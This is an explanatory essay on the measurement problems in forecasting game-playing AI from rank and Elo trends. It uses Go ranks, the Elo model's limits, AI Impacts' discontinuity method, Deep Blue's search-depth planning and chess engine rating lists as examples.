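# Why extrapolating skill ranks misforecasts sudden jumps in game-playing AI

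## How ranks and ratings measure playing strength

Programs that play chess, Go and poker are among the oldest projects in artificial intelligence, and people have mostly judged them by the measures already used for human players. Go players hold ranks, and chess players have ratings, which are numbers that a federation computes from their results. Either measure makes it easy to plot a program's progress over time and mark the human champion's level on the same chart. A forecaster can then extend the line to estimate the year in which the program will reach that level.

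Forecasters have extended the trend in a program's rank after years of steady improvement, only for the program to pass the best humans years before the projected date. Part of the error may come from the program's makers finding a better method. Part may also come from using ranks, because a straight line on a chart of ranks is a much weaker basis for extrapolation than one on a chart of temperatures. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what kind of numbers ranks and ratings are.

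### Order and distance

The usual vocabulary for scales comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946), which sorts them by how their numbers can be changed without losing the information they carry. A nominal scale only labels things, like the numbers on football shirts, so the labels can be swapped freely. An ordinal scale puts things in order, as the hardness scale for minerals does, and any change that keeps the order gives an equally good scale. On an interval scale, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere, so one may only multiply by a positive constant and add another constant, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so one may only multiply by a positive constant.

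Ranks are ordinal until someone shows otherwise, so a forecast that extrapolates them can change greatly with how the ranks are numbered. Suppose a game has twelve ranks, the champion holds rank 12, and a program climbs one rank a year, from rank 1 in 2000 to rank 6 in 2005. A straight line through those ranks reaches the champion in 2011. Now suppose the federation renumbers everything above rank 6 in half steps, so that 7 becomes 6.5, 8 becomes 7, and the champion's 12 becomes 9. The order of players and the program's record up to 2005 are unchanged, but the line now reaches the champion in 2008. If the federation instead squares the original numbers, the program goes from 1 to 36 and the champion stands at 144. Extrapolating the program's average gain of 7 a year then gives 2020.

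The squared ranks give the forecaster at least some warning, since the record visibly bends upwards. The half steps are worse, because the two numberings differ only in ranks that the program has not reached yet, so the forecaster could not use any amount of data on its past to choose between them.

Changing the numbers assigned to the ranks changes the forecast of when the program will beat the champion, but not when it does. Similarly, we can't tell how much a program has improved from "one rank a year" or "a leap of three ranks" unless we have a reason to think the steps between ranks are equal.

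Stevens accepted that psychologists often got useful results by averaging ordinal scores, and warned only that such averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. But he objected to drawing a straight line between two points within a single class, because nobody has established that the steps of an ordinal scale are even. A forecaster who extends the line past the last data point makes the same assumption of even steps, with less evidence for it.

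### Go ranks and handicap stones

Treating ranks as equal steps is more justified in Go than in most ranking systems, because amateur Go ranks are tied to handicaps. Kyu ranks count down from 20 or 30 for beginners to 1 kyu. Amateur dan ranks then count up from 1 dan to about 7, and professionals have a separate series from 1 to 9 dan. When amateurs of different ranks meet, the weaker player can start with free stones on the board, called handicap stones. Roughly one stone per rank of difference should make the game about even.

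Go ranks are not evenly spaced, even when measured in handicap stones. In the Australian Go Association's *AGA rating system*, a 7 dan is less than one stone stronger than a 6 dan. Professional ranks are closer together still. The European Go Federation's *EGF Official ratings system* puts 100 points between neighbouring amateur ranks and, provisionally, 30 between professional ones.

The effect of a one-rank advantage on winning chances also varies with the players' level. Under the European formula, the odds that the stronger player wins an even game are ((3300 − w)/(3300 − s))^7, where s and w are the stronger and the weaker player's points. A 19 kyu has about a 56 percent chance of beating a 20 kyu, while a 6 dan has about a 72 percent chance of beating a 5 dan, even though both pairs are one rank and 100 points apart. Equal steps in handicap therefore don't correspond to equal steps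 in winning chances, which are what a forecaster needs to predict when a program will win even games against the champion.

### The Elo formula

Chess federations based their rating scale on winning chances from the start. In 1959 Arpad Elo, a physicist, took charge of a committee to revise the United States Chess Federation's rating system, and the World Chess Federation, FIDE, adopted his system in 1970. In *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, Elo (1978) considered Stevens's four types of scale and chose an interval scale, to show how much stronger one player is than another. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, and Elo treated the numbers themselves as arbitrary. He kept 2000 as the level of a strong club player, and classes 200 points wide, because chess players were used to them.

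In the form now in general use, a player whose rating is d points above the opponent's has

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Elo's own table came from a slightly different curve, the normal distribution, and the two agree closely until the gap is wide.

| Rating gap | Expected score, formula above | Expected score, Elo's 1978 table | Odds under the formula |
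|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 10 to 1 |
| 600 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 32 to 1 |

After an event, a player who scored W points when the ratings predicted E gains K × (W − E) rating points, where K was between 10 and 32 in Elo's day. Ratings rise for players who beat their predictions and fall for the others, until the rating gaps between players roughly match their results.

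One can also convert a Go stone into Elo points, though people disagree on the rate. *Elo Win Probability Calculator* (Labelle, 2016) collects estimates from about 50 points per stone, on a server whose typical player is around 4 kyu, to about 300 for professionals. Labelle calls the extrapolation behind the professional figure bold.

The Elo formula has another form, and it matters more for forecasting. In a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, every player i has a positive strength γ_i, and the expected score of i against j is

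γ_i / (γ_i + γ_j).

Divide top and bottom by γ_i and this becomes 1 / (1 + γ_j/γ_i). It matches the Elo formula if γ_j/γ_i equals 10^(−d/400), where d is i's rating minus j's. That holds for every pair of players when

rating = 400 × log10(γ),

give or take a constant that is the same for everyone. An Elo rating is thus the logarithm of a Bradley–Terry strength, and equal gains in rating multiply the strength by equal factors. A program that gains 50 points a year grows about 1.33 times stronger every year and ten times stronger in eight years. A straight line in Elo is exponential growth in strength.

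Which chart of playing strength seems to show steady progress depends partly on habit, and that habit can hide patterns in the data. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) studied how programs improve with more computing resources. They point out that researchers had at times overlooked power laws in their own results. On an Elo chart, a power law in strength appears as a straight line against the logarithm of the resources.

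Elo is only an interval scale of winning odds. The formula doesn't imply that gaining 100 points takes as much effort or time near the top as near the bottom. Elo ratings may rise in a straight line for a while, but the scale gives no reason to expect that trend to continue.

### Where the Elo model fails

Even the claim about winning odds rests on assumptions, including the shape of the curve. Labelle compares the logistic curve, used in the formula above, with the normal curve and doesn't know which to prefer. If A scores 80 percent against B, and B scores 80 percent against C, he calculates that A would score 94.1 percent against C under the logistic curve and 95.4 percent under the normal curve.

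In *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, Berg tested the logistic formula on about 2.1 million games between people rated 2000 or more and nearly 100,000 games between chess engines rated above 2900. The formula predicted results fairly well. Its largest error came from ignoring White's advantage from moving first, which is worth about 35 rating points among people and 39 among engines. When the ratings were far apart, the weaker player did better than the formula predicts among people but worse among engines. A given rating gap therefore seems to mean a more lopsided contest on an engine list than on a human one.

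The formula is least useful when one side wins every game, because no finite rating gap corresponds to a score of 100 percent. FIDE's regulations (2023) assign a notional 800 points in that case. FIDE also long counted any gap above 400 points as 400, and has since dropped that rule only for players rated 2650 and above. A program that wins every game of a match has shown that it is stronger by an unknown and possibly very large amount, so the rating plotted for it depends a good deal on convention.

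Under the Elo model, the rating gap between the strongest and weakest programs in a set should also equal the sum of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking. Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model* by measuring the strongest-to-weakest gap directly. In their experiments it did not equal the sum, and they concluded that the model describes large differences poorly.

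Their data also contain a large jump in Killall-Go, a variant in which White wins by keeping a single stone alive. They built a ladder of programs, each of which ran 50 more simulations per move than the one below. With ten programs and a handicap of four stones, the ladder spanned 774 rating points. Adding an eleventh program raised the span to 1,191. In ordinary Go, adding the eleventh program raised the span from 328 points to 329. A forecaster who had seen only the first ten programs would have had little reason to expect the same small increase in computing to have such different effects in the two games.

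Rating each player with a single number also assumes that results are transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. This assumption fails completely in rock-paper-scissors. Most real games mix a transitive part with some cycles, according to *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023), but *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) notes that most research on Elo assumes transitivity. Chess and Go are probably among the safer cases. In *On the Limitations of Elo*, Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) count both as mostly transitive, and the video game StarCraft II as much less so. Poker researchers can avoid the question by measuring exploitability, which is how much a strategy loses on average to the opponent best suited to beat it.

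But Elo can get the order wrong even when there are no cycles. Bertrand and colleagues describe three players. Player 1 narrowly beats both of the others, and player 2 crushes player 3. Suppose player 1 wins 51 percent of games against each opponent, and player 2 wins 95 percent against player 3. Over one game against each opponent, player 1 averages 1.02 points and player 2 averages 1.44. If every pair plays equally often, the fitted Elo ratings follow the total scores, so player 2 is rated above player 1 despite losing to him more often than not.

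This complicates forecasts about champions, because a program could narrowly beat the champion in a match despite having a lower rating, or lose despite having a higher one. Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player two numbers, u and v, and putting u_i·v_j − v_i·u_j through the logistic curve in place of Elo's simple difference in ratings. If every v equals 1, this is the same as Elo. The two-number model puts the three players in the right order, but it no longer gives forecasters one trend line to extend.

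Then there is the rating pool, the set of players whose games against one another fix the ratings. Add 300 points to everyone in a pool and no prediction changes. Berg's data include engines rated as high as 3,496, and he gives 2,872 for Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion. That difference of 624 points means something only so far as games between people and engines tie the two lists together. (Draws and rating ceilings complicate the top of the engine lists further.)

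A rating pool can also drift over time. The European Go Federation adds a small bonus to every rating update to stop its ratings from sinking. In 2021 it changed its formula and recalculated every rating back to 1996. A chart of a player's rise made in 2015 would probably look different if it were redrawn from the recalculated ratings, even though the game results are the same.

### Jumps measured in years

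Given these problems with points and ranks, one might prefer to measure a jump in years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of 38 technological trends by a group that studies the future of AI, does this. It defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what the earlier trend would have led one to expect, and measures its size by how many years early the progress came. It calls a discontinuity of ten years substantial and one of a hundred years large.

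AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* takes the average rate of progress between the first and last points of a chosen stretch of the record. It then divides the new gain by that rate and subtracts the years that actually passed.

Suppose a program's rating rises from 2000 to 2400 in ten years, or 40 points a year, and a successor rated 2920 appears one year later. The 520-point gain equals 13 years of progress at the earlier rate. Since it took one year, the discontinuity is 12 years.

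The unit is now the year, but the result still depends on the rating scale, because the rate was calculated from it. Suppose the program gained 100 of its 400 points in the first five years and 300 in the last five, and that the game has ranks, each 100 points wide up to 2400 and 260 points wide above that. If the program's Bradley–Terry strength is set at 1 for a rating of 2000, it is 10 at 2400 and about 200 at 2920.

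| Measure of progress | Earlier rate per year | Size of the gain | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo, all ten years | 40 points | 520 points | 12 years |
| Elo, last five years | 60 points | 520 points | about 8 years |
| Strength, straight line over ten years | 0.9 | about 190 | about 210 years |
| Ranks, all ten years | 0.4 ranks | 2 ranks | 4 years |

Every row describes the same program. By AI Impacts' thresholds, the jump is substantial in the first row, large in the third, and too small to count in the other two.

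The 210-year figure is the easiest to dispute because it comes from fitting a straight line to a curved series, though that mistake is easy to make with only three or four data points. AI Impacts generally treats a series as exponential if it curves upwards, and an exponential fitted to the ten years of strength data necessarily gives 12 years again. The ranks can't be corrected this way, because their past record is as straight as the Elo record and gives no sign that the upper ranks are wider.

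Choosing a baseline also requires judgement. AI Impacts' researchers judge where a trend begins, and they start a new, faster trend only after two surprisingly quick steps in a row. They call a jump "robust" only if it clearly breaks with a well-formed trend. This helps with noisy data but doesn't settle which scale to use.

In real cases, the size of a jump depends on the assumed trend about as much as it does in the invented one. AI Impacts reports that the steamship *Great Eastern* was roughly 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. Land speed records have no discontinuity of more than ten years when compared with a single straight line through the whole history, but they have four, of between 12 and 25 years, when compared with several shorter lines. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* assumes that the Elo ratings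 of the best chess programs rise linearly, which amounts to assuming that their strength grows exponentially.

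## Computer chess up to 1997, forecast from search depth

Extending a trend worked better for chess than for any other game. On 11 May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue won a six-game match against Garry Kasparov, the world champion. A forecaster extending the rating trend from the early 1990s could have predicted that date to within a few years. Forecasters also had good reason to trust the trend, because a chess program's rating rose fairly evenly with the depth of its search, depth depended on computer speed, and engineers knew roughly how fast their next machine would be.

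### How a chess program searches

A chess program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those, and so on to a chosen depth. Programmers count depth in plies, where one ply is a move by one side. At the end of each sequence, an evaluation function scores the position, mainly by counting pieces and adjusting for factors such as king safety. The program then works backwards. Where it is to move, it takes the highest score among the next positions, and where the opponent is to move, it takes the lowest. This gives a score for every move it could play now.

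A typical position has about 38 legal moves, so each further ply would multiply the work by 38. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning cuts this factor to about six, according to *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990). Once the program finds one reply that refutes a move, it can skip the other replies to that move, but it must check every answer to the refuting reply to be sure the refutation works. At best, it therefore examines all the moves at only half of the plies, which makes the average factor the square root of 38, or 6.2. David Levy and Monty Newborn gave the same sixfold estimate in a 1991 book, according to *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013).

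A machine that runs k times faster thus gains log(k)/log(6) plies, so a sixfold speed-up adds one ply and a thousandfold speed-up adds just under four.

Better software can also substitute for extra plies. A program that stops searching after it wins a knight for a pawn may miss that the opponent recaptures on the next move, so nearly all programs keep following captures until the position settles. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, cites an early measurement that found this addition equivalent to four more plies of ordinary search. It multiplied the number of positions searched by two to four, whereas four more plies would have multiplied it by up to a thousand.

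### What one more ply was worth

Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories measured the value of an extra ply by having his chess machine Belle play an otherwise identical version of itself that searched one ply deeper. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) describes two rounds of these tests, both with 20 games per match. In the first, from 1982, Belle gained an average of 246 rating points per ply at depths from 3 to 8. In the second, a year later, the average gain was 217 points at depths from 4 to 9.

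Grace reports that each extra ply added about 200 rating points between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000, and less above 2,000, which was roughly the level of the best programs in 1980. Returns to deeper search therefore seemed to diminish at the ratings later programs would need to reach, and a forecaster who relied on that trend would have predicted a later date for the first computer champion.

The flattening did not appear in later machines. Hsu, Campbell and Hoane (1995), in *Deep Blue System Overview*, report that Deep Thought and, to a lesser degree, Hitech, two leading machines of the late 1980s, played well above what Belle's curve predicted for their speed. Hsu and his colleagues weren't sure why. Belle's design may have been poorly suited to deep search, or the later machines may have gained by searching forcing lines more deeply than other lines.

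It may also have been noise. In one match, Belle at 5 plies beat Belle at 4 plies by 14½ points to 5½. The Elo formula converts that score to a gap of 168 rating points, but Heinz's method of calculating uncertainty gives a range of about 20 to 430. Heinz reanalysed all seven self-play experiments published before his own and found that none had enough games to measure the gains with confidence. He estimated that each match needed at least about 1,000 games.

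He then ran the test properly with Fritz 6, a leading commercial program. Depths went from 5 to 12 plies, and in the final version each match had 3,000 games. Haworth, in *Self-Play*, gives the results:

| Match (plies) | Score of the deeper side | Rating gain |
|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 71% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 73% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 69% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 68% | 134 |
| 10 against 9 | 66% | 115 |
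| 11 against 10 | 63% | 92 |
| 12 against 11 | 62% | 84 |

Heinz concluded with 95 percent confidence that each further ply was worth less at greater depths, and Haworth's recalculation strengthened the result. The seven one-ply steps added 890 rating points in total, compared with 1,400 if each had added 200. Oddly, the side searching less deeply won about 11 percent of the games at almost every depth, while draws rose from about 30 to 53 percent as depth increased.

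Fritz's curve may not hold for other programs. In tests on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games, Guid and Bratko found that diminishing returns depend partly on the quality of the evaluation function. Diminishing returns also depend on the game. Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues noted in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (1997) that extra plies had brought shrinking benefits in Othello and checkers while chess experiments still showed steady gains.

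Self-play also tends to overstate how much searching deeper helps against other opponents. Two copies of a program share the same evaluation function and gaps in knowledge, so they differ almost only in search depth. A different opponent can have advantages that searching another ply doesn't overcome, such as a better grasp of long-term weaknesses. Games between different programs can also mislead. Hsu's chess chips scored 95 percent in 40 games against commercial programs, which implied a lead of 300 to 500 rating points. He disregarded the figure as a measure of real strength because the chips had repeatedly exploited serious weaknesses in those programs.

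Testing a program against a fixed set of outside opponents avoids the problem of having it play near-copies of itself. Alsakka (2026) tested a small neural-network program against a ladder of opponents made from Stockfish, a strong free chess program, and found a gain of about 55 rating points per doubling of search. That is roughly 140 points for a sixfold increase, well below Belle's figures. However, the two programs search so differently that self-play can't explain the whole gap.

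### Planning Deep Blue

The Deep Blue team used the value of a ply to decide how fast to make their machine. Feng-hsiung Hsu, Murray Campbell and others had built Deep Thought as graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University. Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament game in 1988 and lost a two-game exhibition match to Kasparov in October 1989.

Kasparov was about 350 rating points stronger than Deep Thought. The team added 200 points because he had studied all of the machine's games, which made the gap 550. At 200 points per ply, closing it would take 2.75 more plies of search, rounded to three. Each extra ply multiplies the work by six, so three multiply it by 216. Deep Thought searched about 700,000 positions per second, so its successor would need to search at least 150 million per second.

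This calculation is sensitive to the rating gain assumed for each increase in speed. The same paper also gives the gain as "close to 100" points per doubling of speed, but 200 points per ply is only 77 per doubling, because each extra ply requires a sixfold increase in speed, or 2.6 doublings. At 100 points per doubling, about 32 million positions per second would have closed the gap.

Even so, the machine that won was close to the target. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu's *Deep Blue* (2001) reports that the version that lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996 searched 50 to 100 million positions per second. The version that beat him 3½–2½ in 1997 averaged 126 million. The table applies the 200-point rule to both versions, first with the plain rating gap and then with the allowance for preparation.

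| Version | Forecast lead over Kasparov, from a 350-point gap | Forecast lead, from a 550-point gap | Lead implied by the match score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 130 to 200 | −70 to 0 | −120 |
| 1997 | 230 | 30 | 60 |

The forecast works only with the extra 200 points, which were a reasonable guess. In 1984 Levy, an International Master, beat the program Cray Blitz 4–0, although by Hsu's account the two were of comparable strength. In 1996 Kasparov was level with Deep Blue after four games, then worked out its weaknesses and won the last two.

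Between the two matches, the team more than doubled the number of chips to make the machine faster, but Campbell and colleagues say they spent the vast majority of their time on the evaluation function, which grew from about 6,400 features to over 8,000. In 1990 the team had believed that speed alone would be enough to seriously challenge the champion. After the rematch, Hsu warned in the slides of his talk *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess* that speed alone might not be enough.

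The team was much less accurate about the date. In 1990 it was planning a machine that would search a billion positions per second and, if the trend held, play at a level of 3400. By the same arithmetic as before, a thousandfold speed-up adds 3.9 plies, which is worth about 770 points on top of Deep Thought's 2600. The article suggested that this machine might beat the champion as soon as 1992. But the new chip took more than three years to design, and the Deep Blue of 1997 ran at about an eighth of the planned speed. Forecasting a date from a rule that links speed to strength also requires forecasting when the hardware will be ready.

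### Other forecasts of a computer champion

People who relied on judgement predicted some advances too early and others too late. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, predicted a computer champion before 1967. Asked in January 1988 whether a computer could beat a grandmaster before 2000, Kasparov answered "No way", ten months before Larsen lost to one. The magazine Compute! (February 1990) reported that Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery expected a computer champion within four years. The closest forecast came from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who that year predicted 1998, according to AGIRecord, a website that collects predictions about AI.

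Levy won his bet against chess programs in 1978, but he underestimated how soon they would reach master level. In 1968 he had offered to bet the computer scientist John McCarthy £500 that no program would beat him within ten years, and Donald Michie, their host, took half of the bet (Levy and Newborn, 1982, *The Levy Bet*). Around 1973 he speculated that no program would become an International Master before 2000, and he left the idea of an electronic champion to science fiction (quoted in the Afflictor blog post *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*). Deep Thought was playing at grandmaster level by 1988, and it beat Levy 4–0 in December 1989.

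A simple rating trend does better than Levy's second forecast. In 1994 L. Stephen Coles calculated that the best program had gained about forty points a year since 1960. In 1966 the best program played near the bottom of the American federation's Class C, which starts at 1400. Forty points a year from there gives 1880 in 1978, far below the 2380 that Regan gives for Levy in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, and reaches Levy's level in 1990. (This mixes American and international ratings, which differ somewhat.)

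Computers were 350 points behind Kasparov in October 1989, and on this trend they would catch him in 1998. Adding the 200 points for preparation moves the date to 2003.

The roboticist Hans Moravec drew a steeper chart, which AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) reproduces. Moravec's chart puts the best program at about 800 in 1957. A line from there through Deep Thought's 2552 in 1990 rises by 53 points a year and reaches Kasparov's rating in 1996, or in 2000 with the allowance. Moravec published the chart in a book after the match, so it doesn't count as a forecast. The early ratings are also uncertain, because AI Impacts could not find his sources for them and Coles puts a machine above 1000 as early as about 1950. Still, the four dates all fall between 1996 and 2003, a narrow range for a forecast made seven or more years ahead.

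Thompson's method may have been just as good. In 2005 he recalled rough calculations from the early 1980s that put world-class play at a search depth of 12 or 13 plies. Deep Blue searched every line to an average of 12.2 plies in three minutes, the usual time for a move.

The rating trend was steady because its causes were steady. At 200 points per ply, a rise of 40 points a year is one ply every five years, which requires a sixfold speed-up over that time, or a doubling about every 23 months. Computers were improving at about that pace, but the 200 points per ply estimated from successive machines probably included some gains from software. Levy and Newborn came close to crediting hardware with the whole rise, finding that each ply gained through faster hardware between 1978 and 1989 went with a 200-point rise in the best program's rating. Grace objects that this would leave roughly no room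 for better software. Hitech's record supports her objection. Hans Berliner, who led the project, wrote in 1990 that its rating had risen from 2150 to 2413 in five years on hardware of the same speed.

### What six games can show

Deep Blue scored 3½ out of 6 against Kasparov, which under the Elo formula implies a rating about 60 points above his. Kasparov was rated about 2815, so Deep Blue's rating would be roughly 2875. Hsu warned against taking this figure seriously after so few games.

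The match is good evidence that Deep Blue was somewhere near Kasparov's level, but six games are too few to show reliably which of them was stronger. If two players are exactly equal and draw half of their games, each has a 39 percent chance of scoring at least 3½ out of 6. Even a player 100 rating points weaker would do so about one time in ten.

The 1997 version of Deep Blue also played all six of its games against Kasparov, so its results can't show how it would have done against other grandmasters, or against Kasparov once he had learned its habits. Chabris (1997), a chess editor writing ten days after the match, nevertheless concluded that Deep Blue was one of the greatest players of all time. AI Impacts is more careful, noting that winning the match doesn't imply a higher rating. By its account, the top machine rating, taken from a Swedish list of chess programs, first passed the top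 human rating in 2006.

A forecaster therefore has to specify whether the forecast is about when a program will first win a match or when it will be reliably stronger than its opponent. The first can happen years before the second, because a program of roughly equal strength can win a match by playing well for one week.

### New programs on old computers

Deep Blue used 480 special chips, but later tests suggest that better software could have beaten Kasparov on an ordinary desktop computer of the time. In 2020 a tester took Stockfish 8, a 2016 program rated about 3,400 under tournament conditions, and estimated its strength at lower and lower speeds. At the speed of a 1997 home computer, its estimated rating was still about 3,000. It fell to Kasparov's level only at the speed of a 100 MHz 486, a desktop processor available in 1994. A more careful repeat in 2021 gave somewhat different numbers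 but supported a similar conclusion.

A 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 runs Stockfish 8 at about 6,200 positions per second, roughly 20,000 times slower than Deep Blue. The rule that the Deep Blue team used implies that a machine of that speed should have been nearly 900 points weaker than Kasparov.

These estimates could be too low or too high. The repeat matched Stockfish against itself with half the thinking time, over and over, and added up the rating losses. Self-play exaggerates the value of extra search, so those losses are probably too large, and Stockfish may be stronger on old computers than estimated. The starting figure of 3,400 could make the estimates too high, because it comes from games between programs and is only loosely connected to human ratings.

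Running old programs on new computers is the natural check, but it is harder to do. On modern hardware, Stockfish 13 won all 1,000 games against Rebel 6, a top program of the mid-1990s, so the result gives no finite estimate of the rating gap. A comparison over a shorter span, from Stockfish 3 in 2013 to Stockfish 13 in 2021, worked better. Desktop computers became about eight times faster for chess in that period, and in that test hardware accounted for 30 to 50 percent of the rating gain and software for the rest. Grace's estimates for earlier decades are noisy, but they are also consistent with hardware and software each contributing about half.

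None of this proves that anyone could have written such a program in 1994. Regan notes that programmers now set the weights in their evaluation functions through massive testing, and the computers of 1994 would have been far too slow for that. Computers may have been fast enough to run a program at Kasparov's level well before they were fast enough to develop one.

This makes a hardware projection closer to a latest date than to a best guess. It estimates when a known method will be strong enough, provided that the machine gets built and extra speed keeps improving play as expected. A better method can bring the date forward. In chess, better programs could have produced a very large jump on computers that people already had at home. Programmers found the improvements a few at a time, so the jump never came and the rating chart stayed close to a straight line. The chart did not show how much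 better the same computers could have played with stronger software.

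## Chess engine ratings since 1997

After Deep Blue, programmers learned less and less about the strength of chess engines from matches against people. The record of engines' progress since then comes mostly from rating lists based on games between engines. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) kept the longest-running list, from 1984 to the end of 2023. Its testers ran thousands of games at tournament speed, and in 2000 they used games against people to set the overall level of the ratings.

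The top rating on the list rose from 1631 in 1984 to 3573 in 2020, an average of 54 points a year. AI Impacts looked for jumps in the ratings up to 2018 and found no discontinuity of ten years or more. It noted only one departure from the trend, a four-year discontinuity in 2008.

### The jump in 2008

At the end of 2007, the top-rated engine on the list was Rybka 2.3.1, at 2935. A year later it was Deep Rybka 3, at 3238. The top rating had risen by an average of 57 points a year since 1984, and at that rate the 303-point gain would have taken 5.3 years. It took one year, so the discontinuity was a little over four years of progress.

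However, Grace found that the SSDF testers had switched to new computers at the same time that Rybka 3 took the lead. The leading programs had run on a 1200 MHz Athlon processor since 2001. The new machine was twice as fast, had four cores instead of one, and used a 64-bit operating system. Programs on the list gained 120 points on average from the change.

The CCRL and CEGT rating lists, both run by volunteers, did not change their hardware in 2008, but their top ratings still jumped when Rybka 3 arrived. Grace judged that the SSDF jump was roughly 120 points larger than theirs, which matches the average hardware gain. That leaves about 183 of the SSDF's 303 points for software.

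| What counts as the jump | Points | Earlier rate per year | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rise, trend since 1984 | 303 | 57 | 4.3 years |
| Whole rise, trend since 1985 | 303 | 50 | 5.1 years |
| Software only, trend since 1985 | 183 | 50 | 2.7 years |
| Software only, trend on unchanged hardware, 2001 to 2007 | 183 | 38 | 3.9 years |

The correction in the third row compares a gain from software with a trend that also included faster computers. The last row compares that gain with the trend from software alone, which brings the discontinuity back to about four years.

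The 120 points are an average, and Rybka may have gained more than most. A program that could use only one core gained nothing from the other three. According to a rule of thumb Grace found on chess forums, doubling the processor speed adds 60 points and doubling the number of processors adds 40. With another 30 for the 64-bit system, a program that used all four cores would have gained 170. Software would then account for only 133 points, a discontinuity of less than two years at 50 points a year. However, the jumps on CCRL and CEGT fit the 120-point hardware figure better.

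A forecaster could have predicted the gain from newer hardware, though nothing in the ratings indicated the gain from software. By 2007 the SSDF was testing on a computer that was six years out of date, and anyone with a new one could have measured how much stronger the programs played on it.

The jump also mattered less for a longer forecast, because the top rating at the end of 2013, 3241, was only three points higher than five years before. Extending the trend of 50 points a year from 2007 gives 3235. A forecast that treated 2008 as the start of a faster trend would have been much too high.

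The standstill was probably only partly real. A version of Rybka led the SSDF list at the end of every year from 2008 to 2012, while Grace names Houdini as the top-rated program of 2013. On CCRL, the best program of 2013 was rated 256 points above the best of 2006 with the same number of processors. That is a gain of 37 points a year, almost exactly the SSDF's rate on unchanged hardware.

The other lists also have false jumps. In early 2012 all the top programs on CEGT lost around 200 points at once, which Grace attributed to a change in rating method. A member of the CCRL team gave her the same explanation for some later jumps on CCRL. On a chart, these changes look much like the jump produced by Rybka 3.

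### Draws compress the top of the scale

Most experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play, though nobody has proved it. Two engines that play almost perfectly should therefore draw most of their games, which changes what their ratings mean.

If the stronger of two engines wins 9 percent of their games, loses 1 percent and draws 90 percent, its score is 0.09 + 0.45 = 0.54. The Elo formula converts that score to a gap of 400 × log10(0.54/0.46), or about 28 points. Without the draws, the stronger engine wins nine games for every one it loses, which gives a gap of 400 × log10(9), or about 380 points. Both numbers are correct, but the 28-point gap predicts the score of a match, while the 380-point gap predicts who wins the games that aren't drawn.

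The draw rate between two engines limits how large a rating lead the stronger one can have. If half the games are draws and the stronger engine wins all the others, it scores 75 percent and leads by 191 points. The largest possible lead falls to 35 points when 90 percent of games are draws, and to 3.5 points when 99 percent are.

Each year's engine could beat its predecessor nine to one in decisive games while the yearly rating gain shrank because more games were drawn. The gain is 28 points when 90 percent of games are draws and 2.8 points when 99 percent are. On a rating chart, progress would appear to be stalling.

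Some rating lists are already very crowded at the top. In March 2026, after more than two million games, the entry in 4th place on the *CEGT* list had a rating of 3612 and the one in 128th place had 3506 (Schüle, 2026). This 106-point gap corresponds to an expected score of 65 percent for the higher-rated entry.

### Estimates of the ceiling

There must be a highest possible rating, because even a player who picks legal moves at random will occasionally play a perfect game. With about 35 legal moves per turn and 40 turns, the chance is at least one in 35^40, so the random player's expected score against perfect play is above zero. By the Elo formula, perfect play is then at most about 25,000 points above random play. This bound is far too loose to be useful for forecasting.

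Regan gets a much tighter estimate from the score a current engine could hold. In notes for a University at Buffalo seminar, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), he calls a strategy "top-class" if its expected score is at least a quarter of a point per game against every possible opponent. He thinks it plausible that the best engines already manage this at slow time controls, provided they vary their moves a little. Otherwise, an opponent who knew the engine could steer for positions in which it errs. A score of 25 percent corresponds to a gap of 191 points. If Stockfish 17 is top-class, no player can be rated more than about 200 points above it, so no higher than the 3800s. Regan considers 3500 to 4000 a reasonable range for perfect play.

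This estimate assumes that Stockfish 17 would score an average of a quarter of a point per game against a perfect opponent, which nobody can test without such an opponent. If it scored only a tenth of a point per game, the ceiling would be about 380 rating points above Stockfish 17, and if it scored two fifths, the ceiling would be only about 70 points above it.

Regan also tried to estimate the ceiling from human games. He measured how often players chose an engine's preferred move and how much their moves worsened their positions by the engine's evaluation, then extended both trends to perfection. The first trend reaches full agreement at a rating above 5000. But strong engines agree with one another on the best move only about 75 percent of the time, and the trend reaches that level at a rating within his range. The second trend reaches zero error at 3193 for recent classical events and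 above 4600 for online blitz. He puts little weight on any of these figures because the engine analysis behind them is only about 3100 to 3200 in strength.

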